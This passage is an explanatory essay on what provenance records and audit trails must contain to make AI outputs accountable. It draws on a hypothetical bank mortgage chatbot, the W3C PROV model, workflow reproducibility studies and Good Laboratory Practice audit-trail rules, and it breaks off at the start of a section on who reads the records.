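# What Provenance Records Must Contain to Make AI Systems Accountable

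## What is a provenance record, and what does accountability need from it?

A provenance record describes how a particular thing came to be. In the art trade, a painting's provenance is its history of ownership, and computer scientists have adapted the idea to data. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), which introduces the provenance standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For an AI system, that thing is usually an output, such as an answer, a score, a draft or an action. Its provenance record covers which model ran, with what settings and inputs, who had changed or overridden it, and what followed. The main reason to keep such records is accountability. When an output contributes to harm, someone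 has to find out how it came about and who should answer for it.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical case in which that is difficult. A retail bank offers its customers a mortgage assistant called BankGPT, which runs on a large language model (a system trained to produce text) from an outside provider. After a risk committee approves the choice of model and the training data, the bank's machine-learning team fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Engineers write the assistant's instructions, connect it to the product catalogue, add rules to block inappropriate content, and release it to some of the bank's web and mobile users. The assistant is meant to explain products, estimate what a customer can afford and pass people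 on to staff. Loan officers keep formal authority over lending.

Months later a complaint arrives. A customer followed the assistant's guidance towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. The compliance team wants to know which model version was live that day, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. Parts of the answer are in experiment-tracking software, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads, but nobody can say with confidence which version and configuration of the assistant the customer used. The bank is fictional, but Ojewale and colleagues report that records are scattered this way in many current deployments.

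### What goes into one output

It is natural to say that "the model" gave the bad advice. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, objects that a whole service path produces an answer, and that two requests under the same model name can take quite different paths. For the mortgage assistant the parts are roughly these:

- The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training; one exact set of them is a model version, and the bank's fine-tuning created a new one.
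- The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model ahead of the customer's message, and a prompt template is the frame into which the software inserts that message.
- The input is the customer's question, together with the conversation so far.
- Retrieved documents are passages that the software looks up and adds to the prompt, here current rates and eligibility rules from the catalogue.
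- Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web search or an affordability calculator.
- Sampling settings control how long and how varied the answers are.
- Filters, or guardrails, block or alter unwanted content on its way in or out.
- Routing determines which model and which computing capacity serve a request; a provider may point an old name at a newer version, or switch to a fallback model during an outage.
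- Serving software and hardware carry out the computation.
- Release controls determine which customers get which version of the assistant.
- Human approval comes in before release, when a committee consents to the system, and sometimes again when a member of staff checks a single answer before anyone acts on it.

Configuration means everything besides the weights that shapes an output. Different organisations change its parts on different schedules. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, that providers keep updating weights, safety layers and system prompts after release, while deployers change documents and prompt logic. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later.

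Some of these changes are hard to notice. Retrieval software commonly finds passages by comparing numerical representations of texts, called embeddings, which a separate model computes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that replacing this model makes every earlier similarity score meaningless. If the bank replaces it, the same question put to the same catalogue may bring up a different eligibility rule. The book calls for a record of the prompt, retrieved context, prompt template and model configuration behind each response. That record would help the compliance team a great deal, but it would omit the release controls and approvals, which are the parts of the process that involve people.

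### Logs, audit trails and provenance records

A log consists of entries that a system writes automatically as it runs. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. The bank's log for the day of the mortgage conversation might hold a timestamp, a request number, the text of the exchange, its length and a model name. Schmalbach imagines an engineer with about that much information who still cannot tell whether the model name referred to the version the team had tested or a newer one.

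An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did or changed what, when and why, and it keeps the original entry visible after a correction. The Storage Networking Industry Association, a trade body, defines it as a record that enables someone to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events. Ojewale and colleagues want that sequence to include human decisions alongside technical events, with approvals, waivers and the reasons for them. At the bank, one entry might record that on 3 March an engineer replaced template 14 with template 15 to shorten the answers, that the product owner approved the change, and that the text of template 14 is still on file.

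A provenance record is organised by output rather than by time. It links the customer's answer to a model version, template 15, two passages from the catalogue and the approval that covered them. It is assembled from logs and audit trails. The literature uses these terms more loosely, and much of what Ojewale and colleagues call an audit trail would also serve as provenance. The distinction matters because a bank with millions of log entries may be unable to assemble a provenance record for a single answer if the entries share no identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment.

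Two cryptographic tools help people trust such records. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and NIST explains that changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. If the bank had stored a hash of template 15, it could later show that a given file was the template in use, although it could not recover a lost template from the hash. In the ledger that Ojewale and colleagues built as a demonstration, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. Editing or deleting an old entry breaks this chain, so the ledger is tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect the change but the chain does not prevent it.

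A digital signature also identifies the signer, who computes it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the check establishes where the data came from and that they have not changed since, but it does not keep them secret. A valid signature also does not show that the data are true, since an engineer can sign a false statement about template 15.

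### Accountability as a relation

Accountability requires more than records. Most of this literature borrows its definition from a study of European Union governance, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, regulator, auditor, parliament, manager or journalist.

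Scholars have disagreed over whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens thinks they do, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He uses the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen secure redress without being able to formally punish anyone. Someone other than the forum may also impose the consequences, as when auditors expose waste and a parliament acts on it. Transparency is not enough to meet this standard, since a bank could publish every prompt template it has used without any particular body being obliged to read them or able to demand an explanation.

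BankGPT itself cannot be the actor. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, observe that people and organisations are generally held accountable for their own actions and for those of machines under their control. The mortgage case has several such actors, each with its own forum. The bank answers to its regulator, and perhaps to a court if the customer sues. The machine-learning team answers to the risk committee. The model's provider answers to the bank, to the extent their contract requires. Each forum needs an account of the facts before it can begin, however blame should be divided among the actors.

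### Four questions for the record

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen, who says that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" before anyone applies standards or sanctions. For an AI output, those tasks become four questions that an investigator should be able to answer from the record.

1. What happened? A forum cannot question conduct until it knows the event: what the customer typed, what the assistant answered, and what the customer and the staff did next.
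2. What was running? A different model version or template might have answered the same customer differently, so the facts include the state of the whole system at that moment.
3. Who had changed or approved it? Software cannot answer to a forum, so the investigator needs a path from each part of the system to a person or organisation with authority over it, and needs to know what use they had approved.
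4. What would have happened otherwise? To hold the author of template 15 responsible for the bad advice is to suppose that template 14 would have done better.

Supervisors already have a practical test for the first three. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations regularly pick a recent case and try to rebuild it from their records within a set time, perhaps 72 hours to start. The resulting file should contain the input, the output, any human edits and the action taken, all with timestamps. It should also identify the model, instructions and key settings in force at the time, the sources of the inputs that mattered, and a named owner, with the approvals for any later changes. Bouzoukas treats failure as a sign of weak controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. The mortgage bank would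 fail. It could probably hand over a well-written AI policy, but the drill is designed so that a policy alone is not enough to pass.

The fourth question, about causation, differs in kind from the others, and the literature is divided on it. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another, and they leave causation to interpretation and organisational judgement. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) asks for much more. It argues that provenance should continuously provide a measurable causal contribution for every component and the party behind it, so that people can still intervene. This is an attractive aim, since a forum does want to know how much each part mattered, but it is too demanding as a condition for an adequate record, because a list of what happened does not include what would have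 happened if a component had behaved differently.

A record can make the comparison possible. Suppose the audit trail shows that template 15 went live a week before the customer's conversation. The timing suggests that the new template contributed to the bad advice, but doesn't prove it. If the bank has kept the customer's input, the retrieved passages, the model version and both templates, it can run the same conversation many times under each template, since the answers vary from run to run, and see whether the unsuitable product comes up more often under the new one. If it discarded template 14 when it introduced template 15, it can no longer run that test. The fourth question is therefore a reason to keep versions that were not running on the day. Even a clear result would not show whether this customer, given better advice, would have applied for a different mortgage.

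### Why the record has to cover the process

Singh and colleagues introduced the term "decision provenance" for the use of provenance methods to expose decision pipelines. A decision pipeline includes the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, both while people are designing a system and while it runs. They were concerned with chains of systems under different owners, where one faulty sensor reading can cause failures far away without anyone seeing the connection. A record of how data moved between the systems helps an investigator find the component that failed and, through it, the organisation that may be liable. It can also clear an organisation that acted properly. In the mortgage case, the chain runs from the catalogue through the assistant to the customer's application and the underwriters' refusal, so an investigator who looked only at the conversation would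 miss the catalogue and the refusal.

The term has since gained a more precise meaning. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) applies it to cases where a model's output determines what an automated process does next, and lists what to keep: the model's identifier and version, the exact input and how software prepared it, the settings, any confidence estimate, the rule that turned the output into an action, the action, and its consequences. The rule is easy to forget. If BankGPT passes a customer to a loan officer only when an affordability score falls below a threshold, the person who set the threshold helped determine the outcome.

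There are two ways to capture all this, and Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need both. Developers can write the recording into the application, which produces well-chosen entries but misses whatever they did not think of. The underlying platform can also observe every flow of data, which misses less but produces records so large that they are expensive to store and hard to read. Neither method captures an employee's reasons, so someone has to write them down.

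Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, reach similar conclusions by drawing on English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges mostly ask whether the body reached its decision properly, rather than whether the decision was right. For instance, they ask whether the body considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and whether the official in charge made the decision or handed it to someone else. They call a system *reviewable* if its owners keep the records that such an examination would need, from commissioning and model building through individual decisions to later investigations. Cobbe, Lee and Singh borrow the breadth of this inquiry without proposing to bind private companies by public-law standards.

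Much of that inquiry requires no knowledge of the model's internals. For example, an investigator might check whether the template made the assistant ask about income, whether the eligibility rule in the catalogue was up to date, and whether a loan officer considered the recommendation or simply accepted it. The answers have to come from records of what people and software did on the day. Cobbe and colleagues stress that daily practice tends to drift from written procedure.

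For the same reason, Singh and colleagues argue against relying on explanations of the model, which researchers have put a great deal of effort into. Problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose someone gave it or in a mistaken assumption about its use. If the catalogue contained an outdated rule, even a flawless account of how BankGPT turned that rule into a recommendation would show no fault in BankGPT. The bank also cannot examine the internals of a model version that it cannot identify. Singh and colleagues still see model explanations as complementary to provenance, which leads investigators to the component that needs a closer look. If the catalogue was correct, the template did ask about income and the advice was still bad, then the model is probably at fault, and records of the surrounding process will not explain why it erred.

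Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything, because storage costs money, the records could compromise the privacy of the people in them, and reviewers would probably be overwhelmed. They ask for information that is relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the bank to guess which details will matter in a future dispute, and the people guessing are often the ones who would have to answer for what the record reveals. Cobbe and colleagues also acknowledge that a partial record can mislead investigators.

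## How do scientific workflow systems record where a result came from?

Computational scientists had to deal with scattered records long before banks used chatbots. A published figure may depend on dozens of programs that read each other's output files, and a reader who doubts the figure needs to know which programs ran, on which data and with which settings. Many researchers use a workflow management system to run the programs in order and pass data between them. Moreau, Groth and colleagues (2015) explain in *The rationale of PROV* why so much work on provenance grew up around these systems. Scientists want others to be able to reproduce their experiments, so they need a record of each run. They can read such a record because they usually design the workflow themselves. A central program, the workflow engine, calls every step, so developers can add the recording there. The steps also often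 run on other organisations' machines, where a local log would miss them.

The mortgage bank has no such central program. The software behind BankGPT handles every request, but template edits and approvals go through other tools.

By 2006 many research groups had built provenance systems, each with its own format. At a workshop in Chicago that May, the participants agreed that they did not understand one another's systems well enough to write a standard, so they set themselves a "Provenance Challenge". Each team took the same small brain-imaging workflow, recorded a run of it and answered the same queries about the result. In a second challenge, different systems ran different steps, and the teams tried to answer queries across the combined records. These exercises led to a common data model, the Open Provenance Model, which about fifteen teams tested in a third round.

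In *The Open Provenance Model Core Specification (v1.1)*, Moreau, Clifford and colleagues define a provenance record as a graph of past events. Its nodes are pieces of data or other things, the processes that produced them, and the people or institutions that controlled those processes. Each arrow runs from an effect to a cause. The designers considered requiring the recorded causes to fully explain a result, but rejected this because someone could always name another factor, such as the electricity supply. They also expected that many systems would describe components without exact details of what happened inside them. An arrow therefore means only that the effect required the cause.

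W3C took up the work in 2009. A preparatory group compared the existing vocabularies and found that most shared a few core concepts, and a working group turned those into PROV, which became a W3C Recommendation in April 2013. PROV is a format for exchange, so a system can store its records in any form as long as it can translate them into PROV when someone else needs to read them.

### Entities, activities and PROV agents

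W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) builds every record from three classes:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects. It can be digital, physical or conceptual: a file, a car, an idea.
- An **activity** occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities, for example by using, changing or producing them.
- A **PROV agent** bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for the existence of an entity, or for what another PROV agent did. People, organisations and running software can all be PROV agents.

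PROV's relations connect entities, activities and PROV agents, and their names are in the past tense because PROV describes what has already happened. *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it, and *used* links an activity to an entity it drew on. *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one it came from. *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to a PROV agent that had a role in it, and *actedOnBehalfOf* links a PROV agent to another on whose authority it acted.

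In PROV, the fact that an activity used one thing and generated another does not establish that the second derives from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint and generated the picture, but nobody would normally say that the picture derives from the paint. Whoever writes the record has to assert derivation separately, and PROV does not specify on what grounds.

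Association is also loosely defined. The preparatory group had asked for a control relation, but the working group chose a term broad enough to connect a theatre performance to its director, actors, funder and a spectator. For delegation, W3C gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way. A forum can use such a graph to decide whom to question, but the graph doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears.

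### The plan and the run

A workflow file lists the steps somebody intends to run and the data and software each step needs. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, call this plan *prospective provenance*. *Retrospective provenance* covers what happened in one execution: the input values, the tools that ran, the outputs, how long it took and whether it succeeded. An investigator wants both, because a mismatch between them can be the main finding. If the bank's release procedure requires a committee to approve every new template, and the record of template 15's release contains no approval, comparing the two shows that a step is missing.

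PROV mainly describes the run. A plan can appear in the graph as an entity, and an association can point to it, but PROV has no vocabulary for the steps inside the plan. ProvONE, one of several extensions for workflows, represents the plan alongside its executions, so a reader can match what ran to what the designer specified. Leo and colleagues complain that the extensions rest on different assumptions about what a workflow looks like, and that typically only one workflow system supports each extension.

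Leo and colleagues base their own solution, Workflow Run RO-Crate, on RO-Crate, a way of packaging research data. At its simplest, a crate is a folder with a metadata file at the top level that describes the other contents and how they relate, in a form both people and software can read. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* (2021) had already presented the crate as a container for a workflow definition and one particular execution of it. Workflow Run RO-Crate develops this idea and offers three levels of detail.

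*Process Run Crate*, the simplest of the three formats, doesn't require a formal workflow. Suppose a person runs one program to extract the first ten lines of a file and then a second program to sort them. The record describes two actions, and a reader can infer that they are connected because the first program's output file is the second's input. *Workflow Run Crate* adds the workflow file and matches each actual input and output to its slot in the workflow, but it describes the run only as a whole. *Provenance Run Crate* also records each planned step, each execution of a tool, the intermediate results and, if needed, the settings of the workflow engine. It records steps and executions separately because one planned step may run the same tool on many inputs.

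Six workflow systems and a conversion tool had implemented the format when Leo and colleagues wrote, so someone can compare runs from different systems without learning each one's native records. For runs spread over several sites, the developers of StreamFlow, one of the six systems, found no standard way to describe where each part took place and had to include their own configuration file. A bank whose model runs on a provider's servers would have the same problem.

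Another extension of PROV, PROV-ML, covers the making of a model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes it as combining general workflow concepts with machine learning artefacts, especially those of training and evaluation. For BankGPT, the graph would then include how the finished weights were made. The fine-tuning run would be an activity that used the customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies, and the test results would be entities. Plain PROV could hold the same facts, but each team would make up its own names for them, so a query written for one team's records would probably fail on another's.

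### One answer as a graph

Suppose the bank had recorded the customer's conversation in PROV, and that its software answered in two steps, first retrieving passages from the product catalogue and then generating text. The main connections would look like this:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | wasGeneratedBy | The answering step |
| The answering step | used | The customer's question, template 15, the fine-tuned model version, a passage on rates, a passage on eligibility |
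| The two passages | wasGeneratedBy | The retrieval step |
| The retrieval step | used | The customer's question, the rates page, version 7 of the eligibility page |
| The eligibility passage | wasDerivedFrom | Version 7 of the eligibility page |
| Version 7 of the eligibility page | wasGeneratedBy | A catalogue update |
| The catalogue update | wasAssociatedWith | A product manager |
| Template 15 | wasDerivedFrom | Template 14 |
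| Template 15 | wasGeneratedBy | The edit of 3 March |
| The edit of 3 March | wasAssociatedWith | An engineer (as editor), the product owner (as approver) |
| The model version | wasGeneratedBy | The fine-tuning run |
| The fine-tuning run | wasAssociatedWith | The machine-learning team |
| The answering step | wasAssociatedWith | BankGPT, as running software |
| BankGPT and all the staff above | actedOnBehalfOf | The bank |

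An investigator starts from the bad answer and follows the arrows back. The answer leads to the answering step, and that step leads to its five inputs. One input, the eligibility passage, leads to version 7 of the eligibility page, which contains an outdated income limit, and then to the catalogue update and the product manager. Another, template 15, leads to the edit of 3 March, and then to the engineer and the product owner. BankGPT appears as a PROV agent. Software cannot answer to a forum, but the bank can, and the last row of the table connects BankGPT to the bank.

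This backward query lists everything that could have influenced the answer, but does not establish which items did. The table has no *wasDerivedFrom* arrow between the answer and the eligibility passage because the model may not have used the passage. The investigator could add the arrow after finding the outdated limit repeated in the answer. Even then, PROV would not guarantee that the answer derives from the page. Moreau, Groth and colleagues report that the working group could not agree on whether derivation carries through a chain, and left the choice to each application. Treating every chain as a derivation in a backward query is therefore a judgement, which the bank should make openly.

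Once the investigator knows that version 7 of the page was faulty, the more urgent query traces forward from that page to every retrieval step that used it, then to the passages retrieved, the answers other customers received, and the people the bank may need to contact. Some of them will have received good advice anyway, since the model may not have relied on the passage. Including them is a tolerable error when the purpose is to warn people.

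The forward query works only if the record distinguishes versions. Moreau, Groth and colleagues discuss a web page whose first version contains a claim that the second version drops. A record of how people acted on the claim has to refer to the first version, or it becomes misleading. If the bank's retrieval software recorded only the address of the eligibility page, the query would mix customers who saw version 7 with those who saw version 6. PROV's *specializationOf* relation connects a specific version to the page in general, so a search can start from the address and then narrow to a version. The search will find the customer's application and the underwriters' refusal only if the bank's lending software records them with a reference to the conversation.

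Both queries depend on what somebody chose to assert. According to the documentation for prov, a software library that implements the standard, PROV captures an account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV. For example, the bank and its model provider might disagree about which model version was running. PROV handles such conflicts with *bundles*, named sets of statements that are themselves entities, so a reader can look up who made the statements and when.

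### What happens when people rerun old work

A provenance record can also serve as instructions for repeating a computation. In *Provenance-based System Accountability*, Moreau, Huynh and colleagues compare it to a logbook that someone could use to replay an execution and check its result. Several studies have tried to rerun published computational work, and most attempts failed.

Taverna is a workflow system that biologists in particular used to chain together online services. In *Why workflows break*, Zhao, Gomez-Perez and colleagues (2012) examined 92 Taverna workflows from myExperiment, a site for sharing them, and found that nearly 80% could no longer be understood or run. Some lacked descriptions of their inputs and steps, and others lacked example data. In many cases, an outside service that the workflow called had disappeared, and the researchers attribute the decay largely to such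 volatile resources. Even an unchanged workflow can stop working because somebody else has changed a database that it relies on.

Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, commentary and results, allow a larger test. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, searched the biomedical literature for papers that linked to notebooks on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They then built software to fetch the notebooks, install what each one required, run it and compare the results with those the authors had saved. The numbers fell at every stage:

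| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed their required software in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All the listed software could still be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave results identical to the original | 879 |

About 8.5% of the notebooks that the software reran gave the original results. Samuel and Mietchen attribute most of the failures to poor documentation of the software that the notebooks depended on. A patient person could probably reproduce more of them, since a missing library or a wrong file path might take only minutes to fix. But the figure also overstates reproducibility in one respect, because it excludes every notebook that had no list of required software or whose list no longer worked. The 324 notebooks that ran without errors but gave different results are perhaps the most worrying, because no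 error message would have alerted anyone who lacked the original output.

Other studies also found that few notebooks could be reproduced. Samuel and Mietchen mention one that reproduced 3 of 22 notebooks from five publications. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* summarises a study of public notebooks on GitHub in which 24.11% were reproducible and only 4.03% gave the same results. The summary is inconsistent about whether the second figure refers to all the notebooks or only to those that ran. Common errors included missing libraries, missing files and undefined names. Execution order may also matter, because users can run a notebook's blocks in any order and a different order can change the results.

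None of these studies tested full PROV records. The notebooks mostly preserved code and some output, which amounts to a plan and a partial account of one run. A good retrospective record would have prevented some of the failures by listing the exact version of each library and the order in which the blocks ran. It would not have helped when a service had shut down, because the graph only identifies the service, perhaps with its address, and someone still has to keep the service running.

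A crate can include a run's inputs, outputs and code as well as references to them, which helps with re-running the workflow. Leo and colleagues used such a crate to re-execute a workflow that annotates pathology images. They concede that re-execution will not always be possible, and recommend packaging each step's software in a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* warns that a container does not by itself identify the model weights, the training data or the choices made as the workflow ran.

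The model is probably the most fragile node in the mortgage bank's graph. If the provider hosts the weights and retires that version, the graph will still contain the model's name, but nobody at the bank will be able to run it. The investigator could still establish what happened, what was running and who had approved it, but could no longer test template 14 against template 15.

### Recording why a workflow took one path

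Scientific workflows increasingly contain learned models, and sometimes a model's output determines what runs next. PROV can record that a step used a model, but this does not explain why one step ran instead of another. Suppose BankGPT refers customers to a loan officer when their affordability score is below 60, and one customer scores 61. The graph shows a scoring step followed by an answering step. It omits the loan officer's review because PROV covers only what took place, so a reader would not learn that there had been a choice.

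In a conventional workflow, the plan is a workflow file that often contains the condition for choosing a branch, so anyone who has the file and the score can work out which branch the software took. The plan explains less when a model makes the choice, because the file then contains little more than an instruction to call the model. Some systems have no workflow file before they run. Leo and colleagues describe one, COMPSs, which works out its tasks and their dependencies only while an application is running. Its record therefore points to the application's main program and leaves out the planned inputs and outputs.

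*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a systems review from September 2026, argues that workflow systems should record decisions explicitly whenever a model's output affects what happens next, because knowing that task B followed task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. Workflows that change course as they run predate current AI, but a learned model makes their choices harder to trace. The model's output depends on the data and may vary by chance, and its version can change while the workflow file stays the same. If a bank updated the model behind the affordability score, more customers might bypass the loan officer even though the plan had not changed.

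In IMPECCABLE, the review's example from drug discovery, models narrow down a vast set of candidate compounds before computationally intensive physical calculations begin. A rejected compound produces no later results, so its absence from the shortlist may mean that either the compound or the filter was poor. To find out which, a chemist needs to know which version of the model rejected the compound and what threshold applied, details that an ordinary record can miss. A similar problem arises for customers whom BankGPT never sent to a loan officer.

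The more influence a model has over a workflow, the more the system must record. The review distinguishes models that only compute a result, models that choose between fixed alternatives, models that repeatedly redirect a running project, and models that also learn from the project as it proceeds. DeepDriveMD, a system for simulating molecules, is close to the last of these. It trains a model on data from its simulations, and the model picks promising molecular states from which to start new ones. The model's weights change as it trains, so the final weights would not explain an early choice. An investigator would need the model and the state of the simulations from the time of that choice.

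PROV's existing classes can represent such a decision. The bank could record the routing choice as an activity that used the score, the threshold and a link to the model version, and that generated the instruction to continue without a loan officer. Extensions such as PROV-AGENT add classes for the prompts and responses of AI agents, but the review notes that many models that steer workflows, including classifiers and numerical approximations, have no prompts to record. It also leaves open questions such as how to represent a model's uncertainty and whether a retrained model is a new component or a new state of the old one. The second question matters in practice because if the bank retrains its scoring model every week but records it as one component, a backward query will end at a node that stands for dozens of different models.

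The review argues from selected examples and does not measure whether teams that keep decision records find faults sooner. Its case is still persuasive for choices like the bank's, where the extra entry is a few numbers and identifiers. From that entry, an investigator could see which model version gave the score of 61 and that the threshold was 60, but not why the model gave 61 rather than 58. If the bank had also kept the model and the customer's data, the investigator could change one item, such as the stated income, and see whether the score fell below the threshold.

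## What does Good Laboratory Practice require an audit trail to show?

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for laboratories that test whether drugs, pesticides, food additives and similar products are safe. Researchers developed workflow provenance mainly so that colleagues could repeat their work, but regulators wrote GLP in response to fraud, after finding that they could not rely on some of the studies companies had sent them.

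Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Chicago, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the 1970s. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, and between 35% and 40% of all the tests done in the country's private laboratories. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had registered some pesticides based on the laboratory's data before learning of allegations that the laboratory had falsified data. Courts later convicted employees of the laboratory. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also found safety studies that fell short of acceptable practice, and in December 1978 it issued Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations. The EPA then adopted similar standards for tests of pesticides and toxic substances.

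The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), Part 58 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, covers laboratory experiments on animals, plants and microorganisms that companies use to support an application to the agency. It does not cover trials on people or early exploratory research.

A fraudulent study can produce a plausible report, so an inspector who reads that 3 of 50 rats developed tumours needs to trace that figure back to the cage records, the weights and the tissue slides. Part 58 therefore defines raw data as the original observations needed to reconstruct and evaluate the report.

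The Good Laboratory Practice rules concern how laboratories collect, document and retain data, and do not guarantee scientific validity, according to IntuitionLabs' guide to the regulations, *21 CFR Part 58* (2025). A laboratory could keep flawless records of a study that used too few animals, and the mortgage bank could keep an equally flawless audit trail for a bad prompt template.

### The rule for automated data

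Part 58 begins with rules for paper records, which require staff to write down data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, and to date and sign or initial each entry. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the old one readable and add a reason, a date and a signature.

Section 58.130(e) extends these requirements to automated data collection. The system must identify the person responsible for direct data input at the time of input. A later change must not "obscure the original entry", and the record must include the reason for the change, the date and the person responsible. Technology Networks' *Audit Trail Requirements for a Digitalized Regulated Laboratory* describes this as the earliest regulatory requirement for an audit trail in computerised systems.

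If a technician enters a rat's weight as 214 grams and corrects it to 241 the next day, the laboratory has to keep both numbers, along with the technician's name, the date and an explanation such as "digits transposed". An inspector needs the old numbers to see how corrections changed the data. One correction like this is unremarkable, but fifty that all bring the treated rats' weights closer to those of the untreated rats would give the inspector good reason to question the technician.

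### What the OECD documents add

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) for its member countries, and a series of advisory documents on applying them. No. 17 in the series, the OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2016), covers systems ranging from an electronic balance to the software that runs a whole laboratory. No. 22, the OECD's *Integrität von GLP-Daten* (2021, German translation), covers the integrity of both paper and computer data. The UK medicines regulator (MHRA) led the work on No. 22, according to MHRA's *Updated data integrity requirements for GLP Monitoring Programme members* (2021).

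Paragraph 80 of No. 17 repeats the core of the American rule. A change to an electronic record must leave the original entry visible, bear a date and time, and be traceable to the person who made it. Unlike No. 22, the paragraph does not require a reason for the change.

Paragraph 81 bars everyone involved in a study, including the study director and the heads of analytical departments, from changing the audit trail's settings, because an audit trail is of little use if the people it covers can turn it off. Paragraph 98 applies the same idea to the whole system and says that nobody with a potential interest in the data should hold administrator rights. This arrangement is usually called separation of duties. The paragraph gives the example of a laboratory analyst, who should not also administer the software that stores the analyses. An administrator might be able to alter a result directly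 in the database, where the ordinary audit trail would not register the change.

No. 22 also requires the audit trail to stay on throughout GLP work. If an administrator switches it off, the trail must automatically record that, and record when it comes back on. An inspector can then see who switched it off and for how long, instead of missing the gap.

Under paragraph 86, laboratories should know the configuration of a system at every point in its life and be able to trace each study result to the configuration that produced it. A chromatograph, for example, separates a mixture and draws a peak for each substance, and software estimates the amount of the substance from the area under its peak. That area depends on where the software draws the baseline, so two analysts with different settings can get different amounts from the same sample. The record therefore needs to include the settings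 as well as the amount.

The same flexibility allows an analyst to cheat by adjusting the settings and recalculating until the number looks right. No. 22 requires laboratories to keep every such round of processing visible and document the reason for it, whether or not they report the result.

Paragraph 88 of No. 17 puts routine automatic changes, such as operating-system patches and virus-protection updates, under formal change control or configuration management. The laboratory has to decide how much retesting each change needs.

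Finally, paragraph 99 requires records of problems and how staff dealt with them. If an incident calls for remedial action, staff must look for its root cause and be able to trace the incident to the studies it affected, and a study back to the incidents that affected it. For example, if a balance has been reading two grams high since May, the laboratory needs a list of every study that has used it since then. These are the forward and backward queries of a PROV graph.

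### Nine tests of a record

GLP inspectors and many other regulators judge data by a set of criteria with the acronym ALCOA+. The first five letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The plus adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. Here is how a laboratory and the mortgage bank might each fail them:

| Criterion | Failure in a laboratory | Failure at the bank |
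|---|---|---|
| Attributable | Three technicians share a login, and one of them deleted a weight | Every engineer edits templates from one team account |
| Legible | A handwritten 1 could be a 7 | The log stores prompts in a code that only discarded software can read |
| Contemporaneous | A technician writes up the morning's observations from memory in the evening | The product owner fills in an approval after the complaint arrives |
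| Original | Someone copies weights from a scrap of paper and throws the scrap away | Only a summary of the conversation survives |
| Accurate | The balance was out of calibration | The log names the usual model, but a fallback model answered |
| Complete | The file omits a test run that failed | An engineer keeps one good test answer out of twenty |
| Consistent | The post-mortem has an earlier date than the animal's death | The approval and the deployment log give different dates for template 15 |
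| Enduring | A printout on thermal paper fades | The provider deletes its logs after a month |
| Available | Nobody can find the right box in the archive | The provider has the log, and the contract gives the bank no access |

According to No. 22, the four later criteria do not raise the standard, because good data management should already ensure them. They are still useful as a checklist, particularly "complete", because a record of one test answer can be attributable, legible and accurate but still mislead if the records of nineteen other answers are missing.

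No. 22 rules out shared logins for systems that generate, change or store GLP data whenever the software supports individual accounts, even if the laboratory has to buy more licences. A team account is cheaper and more convenient, but any change made through it can be attributed only to the team.

Software can enforce some of these criteria by timestamping every entry and rejecting any edit that has no stated reason. It cannot check whether the reason is true, or whether the animal in the cage was the animal in the record, so GLP relies on people for that.

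### Who has to read the records

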